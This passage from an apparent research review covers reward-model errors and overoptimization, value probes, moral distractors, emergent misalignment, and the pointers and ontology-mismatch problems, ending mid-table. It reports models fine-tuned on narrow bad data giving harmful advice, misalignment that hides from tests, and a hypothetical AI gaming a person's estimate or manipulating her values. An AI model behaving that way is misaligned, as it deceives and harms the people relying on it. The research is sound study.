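These figures measure how often a successful change exists, not how often errors occur in ordinary use, because the researchers kept searching until they found a change that worked. The test with added phrases is less convincing than the one with rewording, because a human rater might also reasonably mark down an answer that ends by warning that it may be misleading.

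The truthfulness rows need even more caution, because all three models ranked far fewer pairs correctly than the 50% expected from guessing. Language models wrote the losing answers, and the researchers counted an answer as losing if its score on an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer was too low. Some of these answers may have been true but worded differently.

To find out what changed inside the reward models, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a model's internal state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any time. For the Skywork model built on Llama, a simple classifier using these features distinguished reworded harmlessness pairs from the originals with 94.6% accuracy. The same classifier was 50.9% accurate, about chance, when it used the internal state directly.

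They then tried two repairs that leave the reward model itself unchanged. One trains a small correction that uses the features to raise or lower each score. On the same model and data, it restored the right order in 81.3% of the pairs reversed by added phrases, but in only 20.5% of those reversed by rewording. It still ranked at least 93.8% of the original pairs correctly. The correction restored 68.7% of reversed pairs when the added phrases were absent from its training data, and 17.8% when Claude did the rewording instead of GPT-4o.

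The other repair, which suppresses the 200 features that the changes activate most, restored 29.5% of the reworded pairs. However, in a check on a different reward model, suppressing 200 random features restored almost as many reworded pairs as suppressing the 200 most activated ones (34.8% compared with 35.4%). The choice of features mattered more for added phrases, where suppressing random features restored 27.0% of pairs and suppressing the most activated ones restored 50.4%. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* therefore gives good evidence that a few features are responsible when added phrases reverse a ranking, but doesn't give good evidence of this for rewording.

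### Outside the training domain

Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built one, *RewardBench 2*, from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from previously unpublished real conversations. In most of the test, the reward model must give its highest score to the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The researchers found signs that developers may have fitted their models to the older test.

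The same Llama-based Skywork model did best in their results, averaging 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at recognizing on-topic answers and 96.7% on safety, but 84.6% on factual accuracy and 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Factual accuracy is the closest of these to honesty, and the model preferred a false answer on about one in every six or seven of those prompts. The base model mattered here too. On maths, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat ones built on a Llama model ten times its size.

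The ETH researchers could reverse this model's correct harmlessness rankings 41% of the time by rewording, so its high average also does not mean its rankings are stable.

Two studies from October 2026 tested reward models on material unlike their training data. *Divergent Paths* (2026) measured how well a reward model's scores separated successful runs by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) from failed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the runs came from an agent absent from the training data, the result was 0.795 on average after training on one other agent and 0.835 after training on two. Including the tested agent in training raised it to about 0.86. But on benchmarks absent from the training data, the reward model did no better than a network that hadn't been trained for the task, and training on more benchmarks didn't help.

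*RM-OPD* (2026) tested reward models that write out a judgement instead of only giving a number. The researchers trained specialists in three domains, combined them into one model and tested it on chat and writing. Its accuracy on ordinary chat rose from 59.43% before this training to 60.98% after it. On one creative writing test it scored 64.96%, lower than the 67.72% from training one model on all three domains at once.

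### Why optimization makes errors matter more

Test accuracy measures how often a reward model scores typical answers correctly. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more frequent, including those the reward model overrates, so errors that are rare among typical answers can become common during training.

Suppose one in a thousand of the starting chatbot's answers cites an invented trial in a form that the reward model scores 5 points too high, and all other answers score the same. About 0.2% of test pairs drawn from these answers would include a faulty one, so the error can lower test accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. Training with the usual KL penalty, of strength β, multiplies the odds of a faulty answer by e^(5/β). This raises the share of faulty answers from 0.1% to about 13% when β = 1, and to about 96% when β = 0.5.

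Developers can also use a reward model without further training by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of containing an error that the reward model scores too highly, the chance that at least one answer contains it is about 1.6% with 16 answers and 63% with 1,000. A reward model can therefore work well when choosing among a few answers and fail when choosing among many, even though its scores haven't changed.

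In the classic study *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimized harder against a small model, the score that the large model gave the outputs first rose and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimization.

Recent results on maths problems, whose answers can be checked, show that a reward model's test accuracy may be a poor guide to how well it works in training. Yang and colleagues trained a language model with several reward models and compared the scores it earned with the share of problems it solved. An ordinary reward model had 67.9% accuracy on test pairs, and InfoRM, which another team had designed to filter out irrelevant information, had 66.1%. The language model solved 66.9% of the problems before reinforcement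 learning, 67.8% after training with the ordinary reward model, and only 48.0% after training with InfoRM. InfoRM's scores and the number of correct solutions diverged sharply during training.

Benchmark scores also predict results better under light selection than under heavy selection. When Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, the results had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores. When they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good chatbots. But if a reward model came from a different model family than the chatbot, or had learned from a different collection of prompts, the chatbot was much worse, even when the reward model had one of the top scores. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported that, among the leading reward models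 at the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training.

Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the method behind a high-scoring reward model to their own chatbot, instead of using the top-ranked model itself.

### Separating the causes

Some remedies correct for a proxy feature that the designers already know about, for example by giving length its own score and setting it aside. Yang and colleagues wanted a method that does not need such a list. Their CausalRM works as follows:

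1. The language model turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers.
2. An encoder converts this list into two new ones, a "causal" list and a "non-causal" list.
3. The reward model calculates the score from the causal list alone. A penalty limits how much information this list can hold.
4. A separate predictor tries to guess the rater's choice from the non-causal list, and training adjusts the encoder to make it fail.
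5. A decoder tries to rebuild the original numbers from both lists, which discourages the encoder from throwing information away.

They trained one model on maths and another on dialogue. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each method ranked correctly.

| Test | Ordinary reward model | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, same source as training | 67.9 | 70.1 |
| Maths, five other problem sets | 83.0 | 85.6 |
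| Dialogue, same source as training | 70.6 | 72.3 |
| Dialogue, four other datasets | 59.7 | 62.3 |
| Dialogue with planted phrase, same source | 59.2 | 70.6 |
| Dialogue with planted phrase, other datasets | 53.9 | 61.2 |

CausalRM beat the ordinary reward model by about 2.6 points on new datasets, a much smaller gain than it made against the planted phrase. On one of the four new dialogue datasets, both methods got only about 54% right, close to guessing. CausalRM made a larger difference to the language model trained with it. After reinforcement learning, the language model solved 74.0% of the maths problems from the same source with CausalRM, compared with 67.8% with the ordinary reward model, though it reached 72.5% with GoalRM, an existing alternative.

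It isn't clear why the method resists the planted phrase. None of the five steps identifies which features cause a rater's choice. The causal list includes any feature that predicts that choice, and the phrase predicted it very well.

The evidence on length is also weaker than it looks. Yang and colleagues grouped correct maths solutions by length and found that CausalRM's average score hardly changed between groups, while the other reward models gave longer solutions lower scores. But those solutions answer different problems, and adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to one prompt doesn't change how they compare. The longer solutions may therefore belong to problems whose answers all score lower. A cleaner test would vary the length of solutions to the same problem.

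CausalRM's main tests cover length, one fixed phrase, and new datasets of the same general kind. They do not cover agreement with a user's opinions or a shift between domains, such as from maths to dialogue. Yang and colleagues leave longer conversations to future work.

### Comparisons with reasons attached

Another remedy is to ask raters why they chose what they did. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a box big enough for toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, the reward model can learn "red" instead of "large". The reason "because the box is larger" removes the ambiguity.

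Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a language model to turn the reason into a direction ψ in the same space in which another network represents the robot's behaviour. It then splits each representation φ into a part along that direction and a remainder:

φ_along = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ, and φ_rest = φ − φ_along

Suppose the first coordinate stands for size and the second for redness. Picking up the large red box is represented as (3, 2) and picking up the small blue one as (1, 0). If the score is the sum of the coordinates, the large box scores 5 and the small one scores 1, with half the gap coming from color. If the colors are swapped, both boxes score 3. With the reason "larger", ψ is (1, 0). Training then requires the size part to explain the choice and pushes the remainders to contribute equally to both scores. Once color no longer contributes, the large box scores 3 and the small one scores 1, whatever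 their colors.

Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that handle cubes and other objects. The table shows the percentage of pairs that the stricter of two versions of ReCouPLe ranked correctly.

| Change from training | Ordinary, one task | Ordinary, several tasks | ReCouPLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube colors swapped, robot gets numerical data (picking up, two tasks) | 54.0 | 60.0 | 82.0 |
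| Cube colors swapped, robot gets images (picking up, four tasks) | 16.7 | 53.3 | 96.0 |
| Background colors swapped (pushing) | 23.3 | 36.7 | 71.3 |
| New task (moving an object to a goal) | not tested | 54.7 | 66.3 |

Guessing would give 50%, so a result as low as 16.7% shows that the ordinary model was using color and usually chose the wrong cube. Training on four tasks helped even without reasons, because the larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the other two. Adding reasons helped further in most tests, but with numerical data and four tasks, ReCouPLe did slightly worse than ordinary training at pulling the larger cube (86.0% against 90.7%).

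With 2,000 comparisons per task, ReCouPLe's result in the first row of the table rose to 91.3%, while the ordinary model, trained without reasons, improved only slightly before leveling off. Raters would not need to explain every choice, since ReCouPLe's result was still 78.3% with reasons on only a quarter of the comparisons.

However, Hwang and colleagues generated both the preferences and the reasons by computer, so the reasons were reliable, which human explanations may not be. They did not test the method on reward models for chatbots. A rater who believes that an invented clinical trial is real might explain that the answer "cites good evidence", and the method would then tie the score more closely to the citation. If the rater wrote "because it is honest", the score would depend on the language model's direction for "honest", and would carry over to new subjects only if that direction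 still separated honest answers from dishonest ones there.

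## Do language models keep the same value concepts from one setting to another?

A language model's judgements about honesty may change between settings even if its direction for "honest" carries over to new subjects. For example, a model could represent two similar lies in much the same way, yet rate one as wrong and the other as excusable because of an unrelated sentence earlier in the prompt. Further training on a few new examples may also teach a model a much broader concept than the developer intended.

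### What a linear probe can show

At each of its layers, a language model represents every word fragment as a long list of numbers, its activation. A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to these numbers to detect some property of the text:

score = w·x + b

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. If x is (2, 1), w is (0.5, 1) and b is −1, the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Real activations contain thousands of numbers. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a text scores higher the further its activation lies along that direction.

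An accurate probe shows that the activation contains the information in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of w to its activations while it runs. In the example, adding 2w gives (3, 3) and raises the score to 3.5. If the model's answers then shift towards the value in question, the direction can influence them. A careful test also includes random directions, since any large enough change to the activations might affect the answers.

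### From descriptions to decisions

*BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes trained on abstract descriptions of a value can detect that value in concrete events. It covered ten values, including integrity, equality and curiosity. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated sentences. The researchers collected a short interpretation of each sentence, and GPT-4o rated every word in the interpretation from 0 to 6 for relevance to the value. The probes were trained to predict those ratings.

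They then ran the probes on stories and on written reasoning about decisions. In one story, children find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. A good probe for curiosity should respond to this story even though the word "curiosity" never appears. In all six models tested (3 to 9 billion parameters), probes scored higher on descriptions, events and decisions about their own value than on those about other values.

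In the concrete tests, strengthening a value's direction also made the models more likely to judge an event relevant to that value and to choose the action that fitted it. Weakening the direction had the opposite effect. Neither kind of steering affected whether the models judged an abstract description relevant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract concepts may act as "stable anchors", but also note that the models were already nearly certain about most of the descriptions. They had removed events with near-certain judgements from the concrete tests, so steering had more room to change the models' answers there.

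The results are good evidence that value directions carry over to clear cases. They are weaker evidence about difficult cases, because GPT-4o wrote many of the stories and the researchers kept those relevant to a value. A probe for integrity could pass these tests and still give a high score to an answer that cites an invented clinical trial.

### Directions for moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate probe for each of the six on small open models, mainly the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2. Each probe learned from 32 pairs of sentences, in which one sentence expressed the moral concern and the other was neutral but similar in length, structure and topic.

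With so few examples and 2,048 weights to fit, a probe's direction could depend heavily on which pairs it was trained on. To test this, the study resampled the 32 pairs with replacement 200 times, trained a new probe on each sample and measured the cosine similarity between its direction and the original probe's. A similarity of 0 means the directions are at right angles. The average was 0.74 to 0.80 in layers 0 to 5 and, with one marginal exception, above 0.80 in layers 6 to 15.

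A direction can be stable in this sense and still fail in a new context, because every new sample comes from the same 32 pairs. If the moral sentence in each pair is also more emotional than the neutral one, moral content and emotion go together in every sample, as honesty and pleasing tone did in the earlier two-feature example. Resampling would then keep producing nearly the same mixed direction, which could rank an emotional text with no moral content above a calm moral one. Reblitz-Richardson found that the six moral directions have an average cosine of 0.26 with each other, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, but the study doesn't establish whether what they share is moral or emotional.

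A direction can change a lot when it is computed from different examples. Reblitz-Richardson computed directions in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 from a second dataset of 30 short scenarios that psychologists had written and tested. For the same foundation, the directions from the two datasets had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21. Random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so the datasets agree somewhat, but less than resampling would suggest. Noise probably explains part of the gap, because the second dataset has only five scenarios per foundation. This test also used a different model and a simpler way to calculate directions than the resampling test, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

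The probes' directions worked better in a new style of writing than their thresholds did. In short stories about moral dilemmas, the original directions gave the moral text a higher score than its neutral partner in over 95% of pairs for every foundation. But when the probes classified each text separately, using the thresholds learned from plain sentences, the authority and loyalty probes did little better than chance. The stories had shifted the whole range of scores. Such a shift would matter to a developer who blocks every answer below a fixed score.

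The dilemmas raise a further difficulty. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony, so care conflicts with authority. If a model represented this dilemma simply by combining the two concerns, the dilemma's direction would lie in the plane of the care and authority directions. At the best layer, an average of only about 12% of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane of its two foundations, compared with about 4% for unrelated foundations. Some of the remainder may represent the conflict, but much of it probably reflects the difference between stories and plain sentences.

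### From vignettes to Reddit posts

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, tested a larger change of setting on 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to predict text, and half were versions trained further to follow instructions. The researchers built directions for five moral foundations, using about 200 short scenarios for each, and applied them to Reddit posts that people had labelled.

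In all seven base models, each of the five directions distinguished posts about its foundation to some extent, though often only modestly. At each direction's best layer, a relevant post outscored a comparison post at least 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At some other layers the direction was reversed, so moral posts typically scored lower than the baseline of ordinary social norms. This happened in 33% of layers in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but only 4% after instruction training.

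The effect of instruction training depended on the model. It made the care direction of Llama-3.1-8B much better at separating posts, but it weakened all five directions in Qwen2.5-7B. It also changed how strongly steering shifted answers to a moral questionnaire. For Llama-3.1-8B, the steering effect rose from 0.41 to 1.42, while the Qwen models became two to four times harder to steer. A developer who finds a reliable direction in a base model therefore has to test it again after further training.

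Yu and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that models learn moral structure from ordinary text and that later training selectively changes it. The steering results support the claim that these directions affect answers, since 68 of the 70 model-foundation pairs responded in a regular way. But a questionnaire measures a model's answers about its values, which may not match its behavior.

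### Judgements after an irrelevant story

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tests models' judgements directly. The researchers collected 60 "moral distractors" (30 short texts and 30 images), divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. In one unpleasant text, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a train station. The researchers put a text before an unrelated moral choice, joined the two with the word "Later", and asked the model which of two actions it would take.

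The choices included 687 clear cases, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. The researchers calculated the model's probability of following a moral rule as

p(follow) / (p(follow) + p(violate))

They averaged this over both orders of the options, since models sometimes favor whichever comes first. The table shows the results for the clear cases as percentages.

| Model | No added text | Pleasant text | Neutral text | Unpleasant text |
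|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

Shaw and colleagues report shifts of over 30%, but this figure comes from one small model, Llama-3.2-3B. About two-thirds of that drop also occurred with neutral text, so most of the effect seems to come from having any extra text in the prompt, and only about 9 percentage points from the text being unpleasant. Unpleasant text had a clearer effect on Qwen3-4B, which neutral text hardly changed. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, moved by about one point. Images had weaker effects than texts, and their largest average shift was under two points.

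The distractors also changed how models judged other people. When asked about everyday actions, Qwen3-4B gave the answer "It's wrong" a probability of 11.9% without a distractor and 33.1% after an unpleasant one. For GPT-4.1, the probability rose from 29.0% to 32.8%, but neutral text raised it more, to 35.5%, so unpleasantness can't explain the change.

Telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant context did not reliably help, and for Gemma and Llama it made the effect larger. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect in clear cases but did not remove it. Qwen3-4B may have shown the effect because it treated the question as a prediction about a character in a story. In its written reasoning after a story about an untidy roommate, it considered what a person in a bad mood would be likely to do. Its moral judgement may therefore have changed less than its answers did, though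 a user who wanted advice would still get the worse answer.

People are inconsistent in similar ways. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which shoppers were more helpful near pleasant smells, such as cinnamon rolls, and people were less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Some philosophers and psychologists, known as situationists, conclude that character traits explain less of our behaviour than we assume. Critics dispute the experiments or reply that good character is a rare skill. We would not normally say that someone who helps less beside a lawnmower has lost the concept of helping. Similarly, an unstable judgement is weak evidence that a model's concept has changed. The researchers gave their distractors only to models, so their results don't show whether models are more or less consistent than people.

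### What a narrow set of examples teaches

When developers train a model further, the examples may change more than the behaviour they illustrate. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on only insecure code and found that it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice and even on answers that express unpopular tastes in art and music.

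To measure emergent misalignment, researchers usually ask a model a few open-ended questions and have another language model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The resulting rates depend on the questions, the judge and these cut-offs. Emergent misalignment can affect many subjects without affecting most answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model on bad medical advice, and 4.48% of its answers to the original eight questions were misaligned.

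Domingues and colleagues built a more careful test from 3,202 questions on eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They excluded questions from the same subject area as the training data, and compared each model with one trained on good answers to the same prompts. These comparison models showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so the bad answers caused the effect, rather than the subject or further training itself. Domingues and colleagues also found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour can misbehave in very different ways. In earlier work, models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice tended to make directly harmful recommendations. Two sets of examples that both look like "bad behaviour" can therefore teach different concepts.

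### How wide is the concept?

Examples of insecure code are also examples of harming a user without warning, and of being malicious in general. A model trained on them would misbehave only when writing code if it learned just the narrow concept, but should misbehave about equally on every subject if it learned the widest one. Li and colleagues found behavior between these two. They took 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer harmfully and, before any harmful training, measured how far each question's activation was from the average activation of the training prompts. After training, they had GPT-5.4 rate the answers for harmfulness.

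The further a question was from the training data, the less harmful the answer tended to be. The average rank correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 is a perfect inverse ranking. Before the harmful training, it was only −0.07. The researchers averaged the ratings in groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best layer, so these figures overstate how strong the pattern is for individual questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that activations from before the narrow training can predict how well aligned a model's answers will be afterwards.

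The format of the training examples affects how far misalignment spreads. Li and colleagues rewrote question-and-answer examples as programming tasks with the same content. In one original example, a user asks what music the model likes, and it names out-of-tune recorder solos. In the rewritten version, the user asks for a function that returns the model's favorite music, and the function returns the same sentence. Misalignment on the original eight questions was on average 52.5% lower after training on the code-format data than on the conversational data. The models learned a concept that included something about the kind of conversation as well as the quality of the answers.

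Researchers still disagree about why training on narrow examples of misbehaviour leads to broad misbehaviour. One explanation is that training strengthens a "misaligned persona", a pattern the model had already learned from text about malicious characters. Other researchers attribute the effect to the intentions the examples imply, or to features of the training process that make broad misbehaviour easier to learn than narrow misbehaviour. Domingues and colleagues note that the evidence for each explanation comes from different models and datasets, which makes the explanations hard to compare.

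The distance result is the best-supported account of where misbehaviour spreads, but it doesn't explain why insecure code makes a model hostile to humanity rather than careless. The persona account at least addresses this. Li and colleagues reject it because ordinary models instructed to act evil did not show the distance pattern, with an average correlation of −0.08. But that average includes opposite results, +0.69 for a Gemma model and −0.66 for Olmo, and Olmo's figure is about the same as its −0.65 after harmful training. A persona could also become more active on questions that resemble the training data, in which case both accounts would be partly right.

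All of this evidence concerns bad examples, and the effects of good ones may not spread in the same way. If they do, a developer who trains a model on honest answers to medical questions should expect some improvement on similar questions in a similar format, and less when the model is writing code. A good result on a standard test would not prove that the training had carried over to other settings, because some attempts to remove emergent misalignment only hide it. The model then passes the usual tests but misbehaves when a prompt contains certain cues.

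### Where the evidence agrees and where it conflicts

Format affected all three. Stories shifted the scores of moral probes, neutral text changed Llama's choices, and code-format examples had less effect on conversation. So a concept that seems stable in one format needs to be tested again in another.

Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B show the apparent conflict between stable representations and unstable judgements most clearly, because both were tested in Zhang and colleagues' *BACH-V* and in the study of distractors. Probes detected the same values in descriptions, events and decisions, yet distractors shifted the models' choices in clear cases by about 30 and 12 points respectively. Both findings can be true, because a choice depends on more than the representation of a value. Suppose a value contributes 3.2 to the log-odds of doing the right thing, which gives a probability of 96%. If an irrelevant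 story subtracts 2.5, the probability falls to 67% even though the value's contribution is unchanged. The story might instead weaken the representation itself. Researchers could check by running the probes on prompts with and without the distractors.

Studies conflict more directly over whether a value has a single direction. An earlier study found that models misaligned by different datasets developed very similar directions for misalignment, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li and colleagues confirmed this for datasets in a conversational format. But in Olmo, the directions from medical advice and insecure code had an average cosine similarity of −0.04. When the model had been trained on medical advice, removing its own direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the direction from insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

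This can be consistent with value probes working on new material, because two quite different directions can rank the same texts correctly. In the two-feature example, one set of weights counted only honesty and another only pleasing tone. Their cosine is 0, yet both rank the honest, pleasing answer above the dishonest, unpleasant one. Value probes that point in different directions could likewise work on new material, as long as the features they detect still occur together there.

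## What becomes of a value when the concepts behind it change?

The features that a value concept relies on may stop occurring together because a model meets a new format or subject, because someone's understanding of the world changes, or because the world itself changes. A medieval doctor who tried to balance a patient's four humours had a definite aim, but modern medicine rejects the theory of humours. An assistant with modern knowledge could help him only after working out, in modern terms, what he was trying to achieve.

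### A value that depends on something unseen

John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, describes this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). His argument starts from latent variables, which are things we infer rather than observe directly. Our eyes and ears receive only light and vibrations, from which we infer trees, cars and other people. Nearly everything we value is inferred in this way. For example, we can only infer a friend's happiness from signs such as smiles, but we want the friend to really be happy, not just for us to believe it.

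Suppose Ana's father lives in a care home abroad, and the home sends her one photo a week. We can describe her situation with three quantities:

W = 1 if her father is well, and 0 if he isn't (the latent variable)

S = 1 if he smiles in the photo, and 0 if he doesn't (the observed sign)

U = W (Ana's utility)

Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that he is well. She also thinks that he smiles in 90% of photos when he is well and in 20% when he isn't. After a photo with a smile, Bayes' rule gives

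P(W = 1 | S = 1) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

After a photo without a smile, the same calculation gives 0.11. These numbers are Ana's estimates of U, which she never observes. Suppose an AI system can carry out one of two plans without telling her.

| Plan | Chance that he is well | Chance that he smiles | Ana's average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire a better nurse | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
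| Coach him to smile for photos | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

A system that maximizes Ana's estimate will coach her father to smile. A system that maximizes what she values will hire the nurse.

One possible fix is to describe the plans to Ana and let her choose. Once she knows about the coaching, she will ignore the photos and choose the nurse. Wentworth grants that this would work for an ideal reasoner with accurate beliefs and unlimited computing power. But Ana can't foresee every effect of a complicated plan, and some of her beliefs may be false. Some plans may not even fit into her picture of the world, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit into a premodern thinker's.

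In Wentworth's example, an AI system shows people pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds a genocide is taking place, but people notice it only when the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The system learns that people want mass killings kept out of the news. Similarly, if raters caught some invented clinical trials and missed others, a reward model would learn to penalize invented trials only when raters are likely to catch them.

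Watching what Ana does would not reveal all her values either, even if she were perfectly rational. Her choices depend only on her estimates. They also don't show how much she cares about people her choices never affect.

### A better model with no matching variable

The example assumes that the AI system knows what Ana means by "well". Suppose instead that its model tracks her father's sleep, hormones, pain, conversations and thousands of other quantities. The model predicts his future much better than Ana can, but it has no variable for being well. Ana's concept might correspond to low pain, or to spending his days as he chooses. The two have occurred together in every case she has known, but under heavy sedation her father would feel no pain and be unable to choose how he spends his days.

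The pointers problem is to find which functions of variables in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, if any do. If the system uses Ana's model, "well" has a meaning but the predictions are poor, whereas its own model predicts accurately but nobody has specified which of its states count as "well". Wentworth thinks that "tree" has a match, in line with his natural abstraction hypothesis, but that "ghost" and "perpetual motion machine" probably don't.

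Abram Demski gives a less clear-cut example in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021). We talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. With five symptoms, connecting every pair takes 10 links, while connecting each symptom to one hidden cause takes 5. Someone who uses the simpler model may come to care about the hidden cause itself. An AI system might represent all 10 links and have no variable for depression, so it is unclear what it should do for a person who wants to be rid of depression.

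An AI system treating a patient should not just convince them that they are cured, nor should it use the patient's cruder model of the condition instead of its own, which would lead to worse treatment. Wentworth suggests translating one model into the other as faithfully as possible. Demski replies that there may be no good translation, in which case the system should fail gracefully instead of using the best of several bad ones. He would rather have the system use models that people believe track what they care about, just as a patient may trust an outstanding psychiatrist's diagnosis more than their own. The system's estimate should track the patient's actual condition, because a system that aimed to agree with the patient's beliefs could do so by deceiving the patient.

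Demski also thinks that readers had run several problems together under Wentworth's title. The table applies his distinctions to Ana.

| Problem | In Ana's case |
|---|---|
| Amplified values | Ana can't think through every effect of a plan, and it is unclear what her verdict would be if she could. |
| Compressed pointer | Nobody can write out all her values, so a short instruction has to direct the system to learn them. |
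| Identifiability | Her choices are compatible with many different sets of values. |
| Ontology mismatch | The system's model has no variable for being well. |
| Manipulation | The system persuades Ana to care only about the photos. |

Demski reads Wentworth as mainly concerned with ontology mismatch, and partly with amplified values. Solving one problem can leave the others unsolved. For example, a complete and accurate list of Ana's values would still contain the word "well", which a system would have to translate. Even if the system translated it perfectly, changing her values might still be easier than satisfying them.

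His point about identifiability goes beyond Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Some theorems in decision theory show how to recover a person's utility function from their choices, but they require far more choices than anyone makes. Leonard Savage's theorem uses choices among all possible ways of assigning outcomes to states of the world. With only ten states and ten outcomes, there are ten billion (10¹⁰) such assignments. Many of them are nonsensical, so watching people could never show how they would choose between them.

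### Learning that there are no ghosts

Wentworth asks what an AI system should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts if ghosts don't exist. The question looks easy at first, because there are no ghosts to be unhappy, but Demski makes it harder in two steps.

Suppose you and almost everyone you know try to please the ghosts of your ancestors, and you explain why people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives by referring to what the ghosts want. Learning that there are no ghosts would then threaten those values as well as your concern for the ghosts' happiness. But a system that knew you well enough could predict how your values would change and act on the new ones.

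In the second step, you do not trust that change. You would eventually find something to believe and something to do, but from where you stand now you have no confidence that it would be good. Demski describes three ways you might react:

- You drop the ghosts from your explanations and keep your values as intact as possible, so you still think lying is wrong.
- You give up every value that you explained by ghosts. You still enjoy beauty and dancing, but no longer attach much importance to truth, family or hard work.
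- You try to work out which values you would have come to hold anyway and which ones the belief in ghosts distorted.

A designer who wanted honesty would get it only from the first reaction. Predicting which reaction you would have does not settle which one the system should act on, because you might regard your own first reaction as a mistake. Demski concludes that you would need philosophical help to decide how to change your mind, and he calls this the essence of the ontology mismatch problem.

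### Mapping old states to new ones

An agent can face the same problem with its own goal. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) uses "ontology" for an agent's model of the states the world can be in. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent replaces that model with one in which its original goal may have no clear meaning. For example, programmers might tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects.

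The programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as thermometer readings, which stay the same even if the agent's theory changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the programmers care about the room, and the agent could tamper with the thermometer. Ana's photos have the same weakness.

He proposes translating the goal instead. Let U be the agent's utility for each state in the old model. A map φ gives, for each new state s, the probability that it corresponds to each old state o. The new utility is then an average of the old ones:

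U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U(o), summed over the old states o

To find φ, de Blanc looks for two maps, one from new states to old and one from old to new, that let each model simulate the other. The agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, translate the prediction back, and get roughly what the new model predicts. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict similar observations. He adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the translated and original predictions and uses a program to search for the maps that minimize the total.

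He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It believes the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost one. Then it learns that there are five. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the search. The last column shows the result of applying that map to a different goal, standing in the third of the old cells.

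| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the third old cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.50 |
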